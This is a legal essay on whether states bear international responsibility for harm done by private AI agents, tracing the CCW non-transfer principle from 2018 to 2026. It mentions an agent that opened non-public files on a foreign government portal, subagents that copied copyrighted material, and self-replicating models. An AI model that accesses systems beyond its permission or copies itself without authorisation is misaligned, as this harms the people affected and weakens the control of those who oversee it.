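# Human responsibility that cannot pass to machines: from the autonomous weapons talks to AI red lines

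## The principle, AI red lines and how states are held responsible

When an AI system does harm across a border, somebody has to answer to the state that suffered it, and lawyers disagree about who. The difficult case is one in which a private company in one country runs an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, and the agent does something forbidden in another country. No official in the company's home country ordered this, and quite possibly nobody at the company wanted it. Something close to this happened in 2026, when a US company's agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. A government in that position can complain to the company, to the people who set the agent running, or to the government of the company's home country, but not to the agent itself.

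In UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making each decision, states have affirmed since 2018 that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Diplomats wrote this non-transfer principle with weapons in mind, but the agents discussed here run on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and were not built for a single use, such as a weapon. The developers, who train these models and decide on their release or internal use, are usually private companies. Can this principle make a state responsible for what such a model does?

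### The talks behind the principle

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that, according to the Arms Control Association, states use to try to control especially harmful or indiscriminate conventional arms. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. This gives the sentences they agree on some weight but also tends to keep them vague. *Convergence* (2019), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes the non-transfer wording from a 2018 list of possible principles. The parties endorsed that wording a year later in the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). The United States and Australia took part in that meeting.

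The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or expert group, drafted the principle. The treaty's parties set it up in 2016, and it began work in 2017. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, states outside the treaty, international organisations and NGOs can attend as well as the parties. The group works by consensus and produces recommendations.

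Most of the group's discussion concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane explains that IHL requires fighting parties to distinguish civilian from military targets and prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. IHL does not help a government whose files a foreign company's agent has opened in peacetime. The non-transfer principle can help that government only if it has some value outside IHL, the body of law its drafters mostly had in mind.

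### What an AI red line forbids

An AI red line is a prohibition, agreed by states or only proposed, on an AI behaviour or use that people consider unacceptable in any circumstances. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a civil society campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asks governments to agree on a set of red lines by the end of 2026. Its organisers define red lines as limits "agreed upon internationally", although much of what they list is still a proposal. A crossing occurs when an AI system does what a red line forbids, whether or not anyone intended it.

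The organisers divide red lines into those on AI uses and those on AI behaviours. Their examples of forbidden uses include handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, and their examples of forbidden behaviours include self-replication without explicit human authorisation.

The red lines on launch authority and self-replication differ in how they can be broken. Launch authority belongs to governments, so a government that hands it to an AI system breaks the rule on the day it signs the order, even if it never launches a missile. If a company's model copies itself onto servers abroad, the forbidden thing has happened, but nobody has yet broken a rule, because a machine has no obligations under international law. Someone first has to turn the prohibition into a duty that a person, a company or a state can owe, such as a duty not to build such a model or not to let companies under its jurisdiction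 release one. The organisers go part of the way by proposing to prohibit the "development and deployment" of self-replicating systems, but they don't specify whose development and deployment, which is what matters for state responsibility.

Richard Moyes made a related complaint about the weapons debate in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), a paper from Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons. Some campaigners against autonomy in weapons argued that autonomous weapons could not apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Moyes objected that proportionality is an obligation on humans. In his view, campaigners who complained that a machine would apply the rule badly were accidentally treating the obligation as the machine's.

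### When a state is responsible

The standard account of when a state is responsible for a wrongful act is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), usually called the ILC Articles. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, took decades to finish them. Bodansky and Crook recount in *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles* that the UN General Assembly commended them to governments in December 2001 and put off their formal adoption. The ILC Articles are not a treaty, but lawyers still work from them, and parts of them restate rules that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) already treated as custom, which means unwritten law that binds states generally.

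Under Article 1, every internationally wrongful act of a state entails that state's responsibility. Article 2 contains the test for such an act, and it has two elements:

- conduct, whether an action or an omission, that is attributable to the state under international law; and
- a breach, by that conduct, of an international obligation of the state.

Both are required. A company's misdeed, however terrible, does not meet the test if nobody can attribute it to a state, and neither does an official act that breaches no obligation.

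Attribution is the legal step by which the conduct of a person or body counts as conduct of the state. As a general rule, a state answers only for its own organs (ministries, courts, police, armed forces) and for others who act under the direction, instigation or control of those organs. The Commission observed that international law could in theory go further and attribute to a state the conduct of everyone linked to it by nationality or incorporation, so that the United States would answer for every US company. States have not accepted that, partly to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and partly out of respect for people who act on their own account.

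Private conduct can still lead to state responsibility, as a 1923 case shows. Assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking the border between Greece and Albania. The Council of the League of Nations asked a panel of jurists when a state is responsible for such a crime. They replied that it is responsible only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to pursue and try the criminal. Under that rule, Greece would not have been responsible for the murders themselves, but it could have been responsible for failing to guard against them or pursue the killers, because an omission by officials is also state conduct. The International Law Commission gives the modern example of a seized embassy. The host state is not responsible for the acts of the private individuals who seize it, but is responsible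 if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it.

The remaining element is breach, which requires a rule that the state has broken. Lawyers call rules about what a state must or must not do primary rules, and rules about what follows from a breach secondary rules. The ILC Articles consist of secondary rules. The Commission deliberately left out the content of states' obligations, so the Articles don't establish whether states have a duty to stop AI models from copying themselves or entering foreign computers. That duty has to come from a treaty or from custom. If it exists in neither, the question of attribution doesn't arise.

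The primary rule also determines whether a breach requires intent or damage. Genocide requires intent because the treaty defines it as including an intent to destroy a group. Where the primary rule has no such requirement, the state's act is enough and its intentions are irrelevant. Damage is not always required either. If states promise each other by treaty to enact a uniform law and one of them never does, that state is in breach although it has hurt no one. Whatever the primary rule requires, under Article 3 a government cannot escape responsibility by showing that its own statutes permitted, or even required, what it did.

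Crossing a red line is therefore separate from breaching an international obligation. If no primary rule on the subject binds any state, a model might cross every red line on the campaign's list without any state being in breach. Conversely, if states had signed a treaty obliging them to license AI developers, a government that ignored it would be in breach even before any model crossed a red line.

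### Responsibility, liability and accountability

Much of the argument about AI slides between these words, and the slide can change who pays.

State responsibility, in the Commission's sense, results only from a wrongful act. It consists of what the state then owes, chiefly to stop the wrong and to repair the injury. Liability, as international lawyers use the word, is a duty to pay for damage that can arise although nobody did anything unlawful. The Commission mentions property that a government duly takes for a public purpose: the taking is lawful and the government owes compensation regardless. It then fits this into its own scheme. The duty to compensate is itself a primary obligation, so a government that refuses to pay commits a breach, and ordinary responsibility starts from the refusal. Absolute liability is the strictest version, a duty to compensate for damage without proof of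 fault or of a breach of law. (In domestic courts people also speak of a company's liability for carelessness, which does depend on fault. That sense comes up in claims against developers.)

The government whose files were opened has to show what the other state did wrong if it relies on responsibility. Under absolute liability, it would have to prove only the damage and where it came from, but a rule making states liable for AI would have to exist first.

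Accountability is the loosest of the three words. Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* starts from the ethical premise that when people are killed, other people must be answerable for it and can be called to account (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems). That could involve a court case or end in a minister's resignation. Accountability can also differ from responsibility in the everyday moral sense. Moyes worried about a commander whose institution has authorised a weapon with very wide freedom of action. The chain of command makes that commander accountable for whatever the weapon does, but it may be unreasonable to see the result as the commander's doing.

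The word "responsibility" is also ambiguous about time. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) distinguishes between a forward-looking sense, which concerns what people must do from now on to behave responsibly, and a backward-looking sense, which concerns who answers for what has already happened. According to the paper, the expert group had worked mainly on the forward-looking sense. The injured government needs the backward-looking one. The non-transfer principle uses "responsibility" in its first half and "accountability" in its second, and the list of principles the CCW parties endorsed defines neither.

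### Ruling out the machine

Bo and colleagues call it undisputed that humans must retain responsibility for autonomous weapons, since nobody can hold a machine accountable. Moyes thought the point useful to affirm but arguably something to take for granted. The principle rules out holding machines responsible but leaves open who is responsible.

In the case of the private agent, the candidates for responsibility are the employee who launched the task, the manager who approved it, the customer whose instruction the agent was carrying out, the developer as a company, the developer's home state, perhaps another state where the servers stood, and the agent itself. The principle rules out only the agent. It is consistent with a court fining the developer while no state owes anything, and with two states being held responsible together, which the ILC Articles allow. An outcome in which nobody is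 held responsible would be hard to reconcile with the demand that humans retain responsibility, but the principle provides no way to prevent it.

This probably did not trouble the diplomats more because other law mostly settles who is responsible, and for what, in their setting. The armed forces are, as Zigane notes, undoubtedly part of the state, so attribution is easy when soldiers use the weapon. IHL supplies the primary rules. Since both elements of Article 2 are largely covered, the principle only has to keep anyone from claiming that the machine is responsible instead. Even there, Bo and colleagues found that states still disagree about what IHL requires of people who build and use autonomous weapons, and that with many developers, buyers and commanders involved, it may be hard to trace a violation to any of them.

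For a private company's general-purpose model, neither element can be assumed. The argument from "the machine cannot be responsible" to "this state is responsible" therefore needs two further premises, however firmly states believe in the principle. One must identify the conduct that counts as the state's, which may be its officials' own failure to act, and the other must identify the primary rule that this conduct broke.

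There are six views on what to do about this. The broadest is that the principle already applies to all AI, whoever builds it. A narrower view is that it applies only to weapons and armed conflict. A third is that a developer's conduct should be attributed to the state under certain conditions. A fourth is that the developer's conduct remains private, but the state is responsible if it failed in due diligence, its duty to take reasonable measures to prevent certain harms by persons or from territory under its jurisdiction. A fifth, more radical view is that states should be absolutely liable for damage by AI, on the model of space law. The sixth is that companies and individuals should be held responsible rather than states.

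## What the autonomous weapons talks agreed, 2018 to 2026

The non-transfer principle dates from August 2018, when the expert group adopted a report listing ten possible guiding principles. It is principle (b) on that list. People rarely quote its second sentence, under which states should consider the point across a weapon's entire life cycle, from early design through testing to use. The group affirmed the whole list "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so states could still argue for different wording later.

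In 2019 the group added a principle on human-machine interaction, and the CCW parties endorsed the resulting list of eleven. Principle (d) comes closer than (b) to something a government could do. It requires states to ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control. In an army, an officer orders the attack, a superior answers for the officer, and military law can punish both. A developer of general-purpose AI has managers, but a customer who sets an agent running in another country is under nobody's command. The chain of command is the only mechanism in the list that would connect a machine's act to a particular person, and it has no obvious counterpart in the private case.

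The group returned to state responsibility in 2022. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes a sentence from the group's report on that year's sessions (GGE on LAWS, 2022): every internationally wrongful act of a state, including one that may involve these weapons, entails that state's international responsibility. This applies Article 1 of the ILC Articles to autonomous weapons. It's useful against a government that claims its missile chose the target by itself and that the attack was therefore nobody's act. But someone must still show that the act was attributable to the state and breached its international obligations. The sentence also doesn't change the legal position of a government whose files a foreign company's agent has opened.

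### Box V of the rolling text

From 2024 the group worked under a new mandate from the CCW parties to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties recalled that decision in its 2025 report. The word "instrument" is deliberately open and could mean a binding protocol to the CCW or a non-binding political declaration.

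The chair kept the draft elements in a "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five numbered boxes, and Box V covers responsibility. The text opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so all of it was provisional.

Paragraph 1 of Box V rewrites the non-transfer principle. The 2018 wording left open who was responsible, while the new wording says that states, parties to armed conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable at all times "for their decisions with regard to LAWS". An engineer or a chief executive could count as an individual, but companies as legal persons are not listed, which is odd for a technology that companies largely build. The words "for their decisions" also make each of those listed responsible only for its own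 decisions. A state would be responsible for deciding to buy or approve a weapon, but the paragraph doesn't settle whether it would also be responsible for deciding to leave a company alone. All of this responsibility applies only "in accordance with applicable international law", which leaves open what the applicable law is.

Paragraph 2 is based on principle (d) but is narrower. It requires states to ensure individual accountability for means or methods of warfare that involve the use of such weapons, in accordance with their obligations under IHL. The 2019 principle also covered development and referred to international law in general. In the September 2026 session, Switzerland's delegate asked the group to go back to "applicable international law, not just IHL", according to the UN's automatic transcript.

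Paragraph 3 is practical and mild: states "should" promote responsibility by providing interfaces that people can understand, guidance consistent with IHL, and training. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed these measures but repeated its view that meaningful accountability is possible only where humans have meaningful control over the weapon. This view has some merit, because a tribunal can hardly blame a commander for an attack that nobody in that position could have foreseen or stopped, even if diplomats have affirmed that the commander remains responsible.

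Paragraph 4 matters most for private AI. States must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations of international law relating to these weapons "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". "Persons" can include companies, so the paragraph could require a government to monitor a private weapons maker, even one that has no contract with its army. It is related to the general duty to prevent harm, on which the fourth view relies. It is also the closest thing in Box V to a primary rule that a state could break by doing nothing about a company.

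It would still not reach very far, because the state must prevent only violations of international law, and a private company has few obligations under that law. Its staff can commit war crimes, and its products can break domestic statutes in a dozen countries. But if an AI agent opens a foreign government's files in peacetime, it is far from clear that the company has violated international law, and no weapon is involved. Under the working description in the rolling text, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines at least one weapon with technological components and can find, choose and attack targets without an operator intervening. A general-purpose model could be one of those components, but it is not such a system on its own.

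Paragraph 5 obliges states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents in which the use of these weapons may have violated IHL. At the September session, Pakistan's delegate linked this to the technical parts of the draft, arguing that nobody can investigate an incident or hold an individual accountable for it unless the weapon was built to be traceable and explainable. The argument holds equally for a company's AI agent, because without usable logs there may be no way to find out whose decision led to what the agent did.

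### The last week of drafting

The expert group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The UN's transcripts of the session were produced by speech recognition and are not official records. They contain errors, such as printing LAWS as "laws" and giving one observer organisation several names. But delegates quoted the same draft paragraphs and the quotations agree, so the transcripts are fairly reliable on the substance of each position, though individual words may be wrong.

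Almost nobody attacked the non-transfer principle. Armenia, Peru, Mozambique and Pakistan spoke up for it, and Türkiye's delegate, who objected to much else, called it "well established". The United States delegate, however, proposed deleting "and accountable" from the first half of the sentence and replacing "responsibility" with "accountability" in the second half, so that states and individuals would remain *responsible* because *accountability* cannot pass to machines. That would have restored the pattern of 2018. The delegate said the change better matched the correct understanding of the two terms, but did not explain that understanding. The United States also wanted to delete the sentence about the life cycle, which has been part of the principle from the start, because it found the sentence unclear. Pakistan wanted to keep it, arguing that states are responsible for the consequences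 of their decisions as well as for the decisions.

According to the transcript of that afternoon's meeting, Australia's delegate said that Australia had listened to the American suggestion with interest and would consider it closely. The discussion about which of the two words belongs in which half of the sentence therefore included both the home state of the company in the 2026 portal incident and the state whose portal was involved.

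The main dispute was over the prevention paragraph. The United States said that it misstated existing obligations, and that states should not be obliged to prevent violations by other states or parties to a conflict. The American redraft changed "must" to "should" and removed the references to persons and territory, leaving states to act on violations relating to autonomous weapons "under their jurisdiction". That wording would leave out private companies, because it would make states responsible for weapons rather than people.

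Other delegations wanted to narrow or soften the paragraph in different ways. Türkiye accepted that a state is responsible for its own organs, even when they disobey instructions. But it feared that the word "jurisdiction" would extend the duty of prevention beyond a state's borders, and asked for "on their territory" instead. Israel and Canada wanted to confine the paragraph to the law of armed conflict. Sweden, which does not oppose regulation, preferred "should" because it thought the paragraph went beyond existing IHL. China also asked for "should".

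France's proposal was the most interesting for the question of private AI. It would have reserved the duty to "prevent and suppress" for violations of IHL, where the phrase comes from, and added a separate sentence under which states ensure that "persons and legal entities acting under their authority or control" comply with international law. "Legal entities" would have brought companies into the text almost by name, but only those acting under a state's authority or control. Developers that sell access to their models on the open market mostly don't fall into that group.

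Switzerland replied that the disputed wording was already agreed language, since it came from Article 14 of Amended Protocol II, the CCW's protocol on mines and booby traps. This was a good point about the phrase but a weaker one about its scope, because Article 14 concerns violations of that protocol, whose rules are written down in detail, whereas the draft referred to violations of international law generally. Ukraine went further, arguing that the duties to suppress and investigate violations of IHL reflect custom and so are not solely a state's internal affair. If Ukraine is right, states have these duties whatever the group adopted, whereas on the view of Sweden and the United States the draft would have asked for something new. Delegates did not resolve this, and a forum that works by consensus has little reason to do so when it can look for a word that both sides accept.

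Only the observer organisation with the garbled name seriously addressed the role of private developers. It said that technology companies, software developers and data providers increasingly shape these weapons, and encouraged the group to consider how states can ensure due diligence and oversight over these private actors. It added that it was not seeking new or separate obligations for companies. None of the delegations that spoke in the following hours took up the point. Bangladesh came closest, in discussing criminal law. Its delegate said that programmers and manufacturers do not incur automatic liability, but that a weapon's autonomy "must never become a legal shield" for people whose conduct meets the definition of an international crime.

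On Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to that day's transcript, he told delegates that he had again amended the paragraphs on prevention and on investigation "to better reflect varying national obligations under IHL". He said the investigation paragraph now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Russia had complained of such interference the day before.

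Adding a qualifier like "in accordance with their obligations" to the rule "States must prevent violations" makes it closer to a reminder of whatever each government has already accepted. A government that has accepted nothing on the subject can agree to it without changing anything.

The chair also deleted a paragraph saying that states shall refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Türkiye, Israel and Russia had asked for its deletion, and South Korea and Canada had wanted a weaker verb. The chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, so he left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but still accepted the text. The paragraph had contained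 the draft's only prohibition that covered making a weapon, as distinct from using one. Its loss may be tolerable in a report on weapons, since using an unlawful weapon remains unlawful. It matters more to anyone hoping to extend the talks' results to AI developers, because most of what a developer does is make and release models.

### What the group adopted, and what states said about it

Portugal and France both liked the revised draft, and they encouraged flexibility over its wording by stressing that it would not bind anyone. Portugal's delegate said that "we are not codifying or developing new international law". France's said that the text was not a treaty, which the group had no mandate to negotiate, but a compilation of elements that could later make up an instrument.

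Earlier in the week, Türkiye had proposed a clause stating that the elements do not in themselves create, alter or expand any state's rights and obligations. The chair resisted because he thought the clause was redundant if the verbs were also softened. On Friday 4 September, a few hours before the adoption, Türkiye made a formal statement instead. It said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. It would read "must" throughout the text as reflecting existing obligations, and only to the extent that they bind each state. It added that joining did not mean it acknowledged the text as reflecting settled customary law. It also said that the report's own recommendations contained qualifiers to the same effect, and that these were essential to its agreement. The statement appears in a transcript that the UN has marked as no longer matching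 its audio.

Türkiye's refusal to acknowledge custom is the most important part of its statement for later arguments. Custom requires states to act in a certain way because they regard it as law. A lawyer might well cite a text that 128 states accept by consensus as evidence of what they regard as law. Türkiye anticipated this and ruled out that reading of its own position. It can't speak for the other 127 states, but Portugal had described the exercise in much the same terms, and the United States had insisted throughout that the group should separate what is a legal principle from what is not.

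The group adopted its report by consensus that day, its chair later told the committee preparing the CCW's review conference (another UN transcript, 2026). The Dutch foreign minister announced the result on the Saturday, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public. The UN disarmament office's meeting page (UNODA, 2026) lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. No readable copy was found, so the report's exact wording on responsibility remains unconfirmed, and only the drafts can be compared with Box V.

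The non-transfer principle very likely survived in some form. On Thursday Armenia welcomed the fact that the revised draft had kept human responsibility and accountability and the human chain of command, and no delegation had asked in the debates to delete the principle. It is uncertain whether the final version follows Box V or the American edit, and even less certain whether the prevention paragraph survived. On Thursday the chair's review of the substantive elements ended at paragraph 47, but on Friday Türkiye placed the recommendations, which come after those elements, at paragraph 46. If the numbers in the transcripts are right, at least two paragraphs were removed or merged with others overnight. Those paragraphs may have had nothing to do with responsibility, but it would be unsafe to cite the September elements for a duty to police private persons without first checking the adopted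 text.

### The November mandate

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to the conference that negotiations begin, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the effort failed.

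The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* uses the verb "develop" instead and reports that the wording was disputed because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". A majority favoured a legally binding agreement, which the United States and Russia opposed. Under the new mandate, the experts will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

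Both descriptions of the decision are fair. After nine years of work, the parties have a text and a deadline but haven't decided whether they are writing law. The expert group's draft report had also recommended that the conference endorse the September elements. Neither Anews nor CNA mentions whether the conference did.

This repetition gives the non-transfer principle some weight. States have affirmed it or built on it since 2018 in a forum where any one of them could have blocked it. The United States, which would be the defendant in the portal case, edited the principle but kept its core. Any of these governments would now find it hard to argue that an AI system is itself the responsible party. Diplomatically, Australia could quote the principle to the United States and expect it not to disagree.

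The principle that human responsibility cannot pass to machines does not in itself bind states, and they first affirmed it with an express reservation about future discussions. They also agree most firmly where the principle requires least of them. When a paragraph required governments to prevent or investigate violations by persons under their jurisdiction, delegations asked for weaker verbs and narrower scope, and the chair partly accommodated them.

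This could change by 2028. If the parties turn the elements into a binding protocol and restore something like paragraph 4 of Box V, the states that accept it would have a legal duty of prevention, and an injured state could cite a breach of that duty. The negotiators have just spent a week arguing over their mandate, and unless they go beyond it, the duty would cover only autonomous weapons.

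## First view: the principle already applies to all AI

On the broadest view, the CCW negotiators' principle applies beyond weapons, even though their mandate only lets them write about weapons, because the reason for the principle is not specific to weapons. A machine has no legal personality, meaning the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, so nobody can sue it. Nobody can usefully punish it either, since it loses nothing from a fine or a prison sentence, and it has no money to pay for the damage. This is as true of a chatbot or a coding agent as of a missile that picks its own target. It is hard to think of a reason why a government that refuses to let responsibility pass to the missile should let it pass to the agent.

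This argument is hard to fault where it concerns the machine. But an injured government needs somebody who is responsible, and philosophers have doubted for two decades that such a person always exists.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in "The Responsibility Gap", a 2004 article about machines that learn. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew roughly how it would behave and could control it. This works for ordinary machines such as cars, where the manufacturer is responsible for a faulty brake and the driver for speeding. But a learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory, and Matthias claims that its manufacturer or operator is "in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour" (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). It would then be unfair to blame either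 of them and pointless to blame the machine, so nobody could be held responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers can reply that they warned the army about such errors, and that a system that makes its own choices will do things they didn't foresee. The commander's order did not determine whom the weapon would attack. The weapon cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow thought that an army fights justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

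Bonnie Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch, made a legal version of the argument in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. She argued that a commander could not have known what an unpredictable robot would do, and is hardly at fault for failing to punish a machine that cannot be punished. Suing the manufacturer is not much more promising, because US defence contractors generally have immunity and few victims can afford to sue in a foreign court. Docherty made an exception for anyone who builds or uses such a weapon intending to commit a crime.

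Mukherjee and Chang describe a civilian case that is closer to an agent accessing a foreign government's files without being told to. A user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches several subordinate agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user asked for nothing illegal, didn't know about the copying and had no practical way to supervise it, while the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. The agents' autonomy thus shields the people behind them from liability. The example relies on US copyright doctrines that require a deliberate act, knowledge or an ability to supervise, so a legal system that required less could more easily hold someone liable.

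If Matthias and Sparrow are right, there are cases where none of the people involved is responsible, even though nobody has handed responsibility over to a machine. The non-transfer principle's wording, "cannot be transferred", doesn't rule out such cases. The broad view therefore has to treat the principle as an instruction to states to make sure that some person or institution answers, because as a description of how blame already works, it would be false in the cases that matter.

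One of the critics' replies to the gap is that nobody forces a developer to release a system whose behaviour it can't predict. A man who lets a badly trained dog loose in a playground can't say which child it will bite, but people can still blame him for choosing to run the risk. I accept this reply where the developer was reckless.

 It does less where the developer tested the system carefully and found nothing alarming, because then there is no reckless choice to blame.

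Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that someone sufficiently senior could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. That would fill the responsibility gap by agreement, but it could also produce a scapegoat. And a company that declines to accept responsibility is no worse off unless the law compels it to.

The most practical reply is that the law often makes people pay without blaming them. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, point to product liability for manufactured goods and no-fault liability for owned animals. Legislators can extend either model to AI agents. Mukherjee and Chang would rather keep fault but make it easier to prove. They want courts to treat a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight and its safety design as a proxy for the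 standard of care. Courts would then trace culpability to developers, deployers and users.

So the gap in blame is probably real but narrower than Matthias thought, and the gap in compensation lasts only until legislators close it. Neither conclusion does much to help the injured government's claim against another state, because the replies place responsibility on a programmer, an officer, an owner or a company, and on a state only if it ran the system itself.

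### Could a machine become a legal person?

Machines have no legal personality today, but this depends on a choice. According to Alexander and colleagues, AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. Mukherjee and Chang cite statutes in Idaho and Utah that deny personhood to AI, and a US appeals court ruling that only a natural person can be an inventor.

Yet legislators have created legal persons before. A company exists only because the law creates it, and it can still owe money and appear in court. Mukherjee and Chang describe another approach, from Roman law. Slaves had no legal personality, but a master could give a slave a fund to trade with, the *peculium*, and creditors could then claim against the master up to its value. A modern legislature could require every AI agent to have an insured fund and allow people to sue the agent for compensation from it. The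 agent could then make reparation, which would remove part of the argument for non-transfer.

Alexander and colleagues go further. They accept that courts may manage today's liability cases while treating AI as an object, but argue that some future systems may be so autonomous and human-like that treating them as objects makes the law incoherent. If legislators recognised such a system as a person in its own right, it could owe duties, and it would no longer be obvious that machines cannot be responsible.

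A developer could give its AI agent legal personality and a small fund, then leave victims to sue the agent. States that want to prevent this have a good reason to affirm the non-transfer principle outside weapons law, even if it sounds like a truism. A state that made its AI agents legal persons would still be bound by its existing international obligations, because under Article 3 of the ILC Articles its own statutes are no defence.

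### The civilian texts

Governments have written similar ideas into several texts on civilian AI. The earliest important one is the set of AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. Its accountability principle makes "AI actors", the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life cycle, accountable for the system's proper functioning according to their roles. This includes private developers. The principle does not mention transferring responsibility to machines, and as a recommendation it does not bind governments.

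UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, came much closer to the CCW wording in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021). In paragraph 35, it asks governments to make sure that people can always trace ethical and legal responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". The word "existing" excludes a new class of AI persons. UNESCO adds in paragraph 36 that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability", and in paragraph 68 that states should not give AI systems legal personality.

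This is the best text for extending the non-transfer principle to all AI. It covers every stage of a system's life, and its definition of AI actors includes researchers, businesses, universities and public bodies. It also touches on the home state's position. Paragraph 42 says states should protect human rights in accordance with their legal obligations, including with respect to AI actors within their effective territory and control, and paragraph 54 mentions redress for harm across borders.

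But the member states adopted all this for governments to apply "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO also addressed governments as both users and regulators of AI. The Recommendation has no rule that a state that neglects its role as regulator owes compensation for harm caused by a company's agent. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and took no part in the adoption.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty, so it would bind its parties. The United States and Australia took part in negotiating it, although neither belongs to the organisation. According to the explanatory report published alongside it (Council of Europe, 2024), Article 9, on accountability and responsibility, requires mechanisms that make the individuals, organisations or entities responsible for AI activities "answerable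 for the adverse impacts" on human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These mechanisms can include civil and criminal liability. Article 9 also requires states to adopt or maintain measures so that those responsible consider and prevent the risks.

Each government largely decides how far this reaches private developers. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must "address" the risks, but it may do so through administrative or voluntary measures, and it must declare which approach it has chosen. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet made available for use, provided that testing poses no potential threat to human rights. A developer's internal experiments could fall under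 this exemption, but if an agent escaped and opened someone's files, it would be hard to argue that the testing posed no such threat.

The convention has no special rule on one state's responsibility to another, and it doesn't need one, because a party that breached it would be responsible under the ordinary law of state responsibility. The more immediate problem is that the convention was not in force. It needed five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and by September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed. A signatory must refrain from defeating a treaty's object and purpose, but this obligation is much weaker than having to carry the treaty out.

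The UN General Assembly's first resolution on civilian AI, resolution 78/265 of March 2024, has broader support, because the United States led the proposal and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. It encourages human oversight, redress and accountability for people harmed by automated decisions. But it contains nothing like the UNESCO sentence on ultimate human responsibility, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

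### The military texts

The military declarations follow the wording of the CCW principle more closely, but they cover military rather than private AI. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) calls for accountability through a responsible human chain of command and control, a phrase taken almost directly from CCW principle (d). The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) affirms that humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of military AI, and that responsibility and accountability can never pass to machines.

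The Blueprint matters to the broad view because it extends the non-transfer principle beyond weapons to military AI in general. This includes software for logistics, intelligence and planning, some of which may run on the same general-purpose models that civilians use. The participating governments evidently saw no difficulty in extending the principle that far. They did not extend it to civilian life, which was outside the Blueprint's scope.

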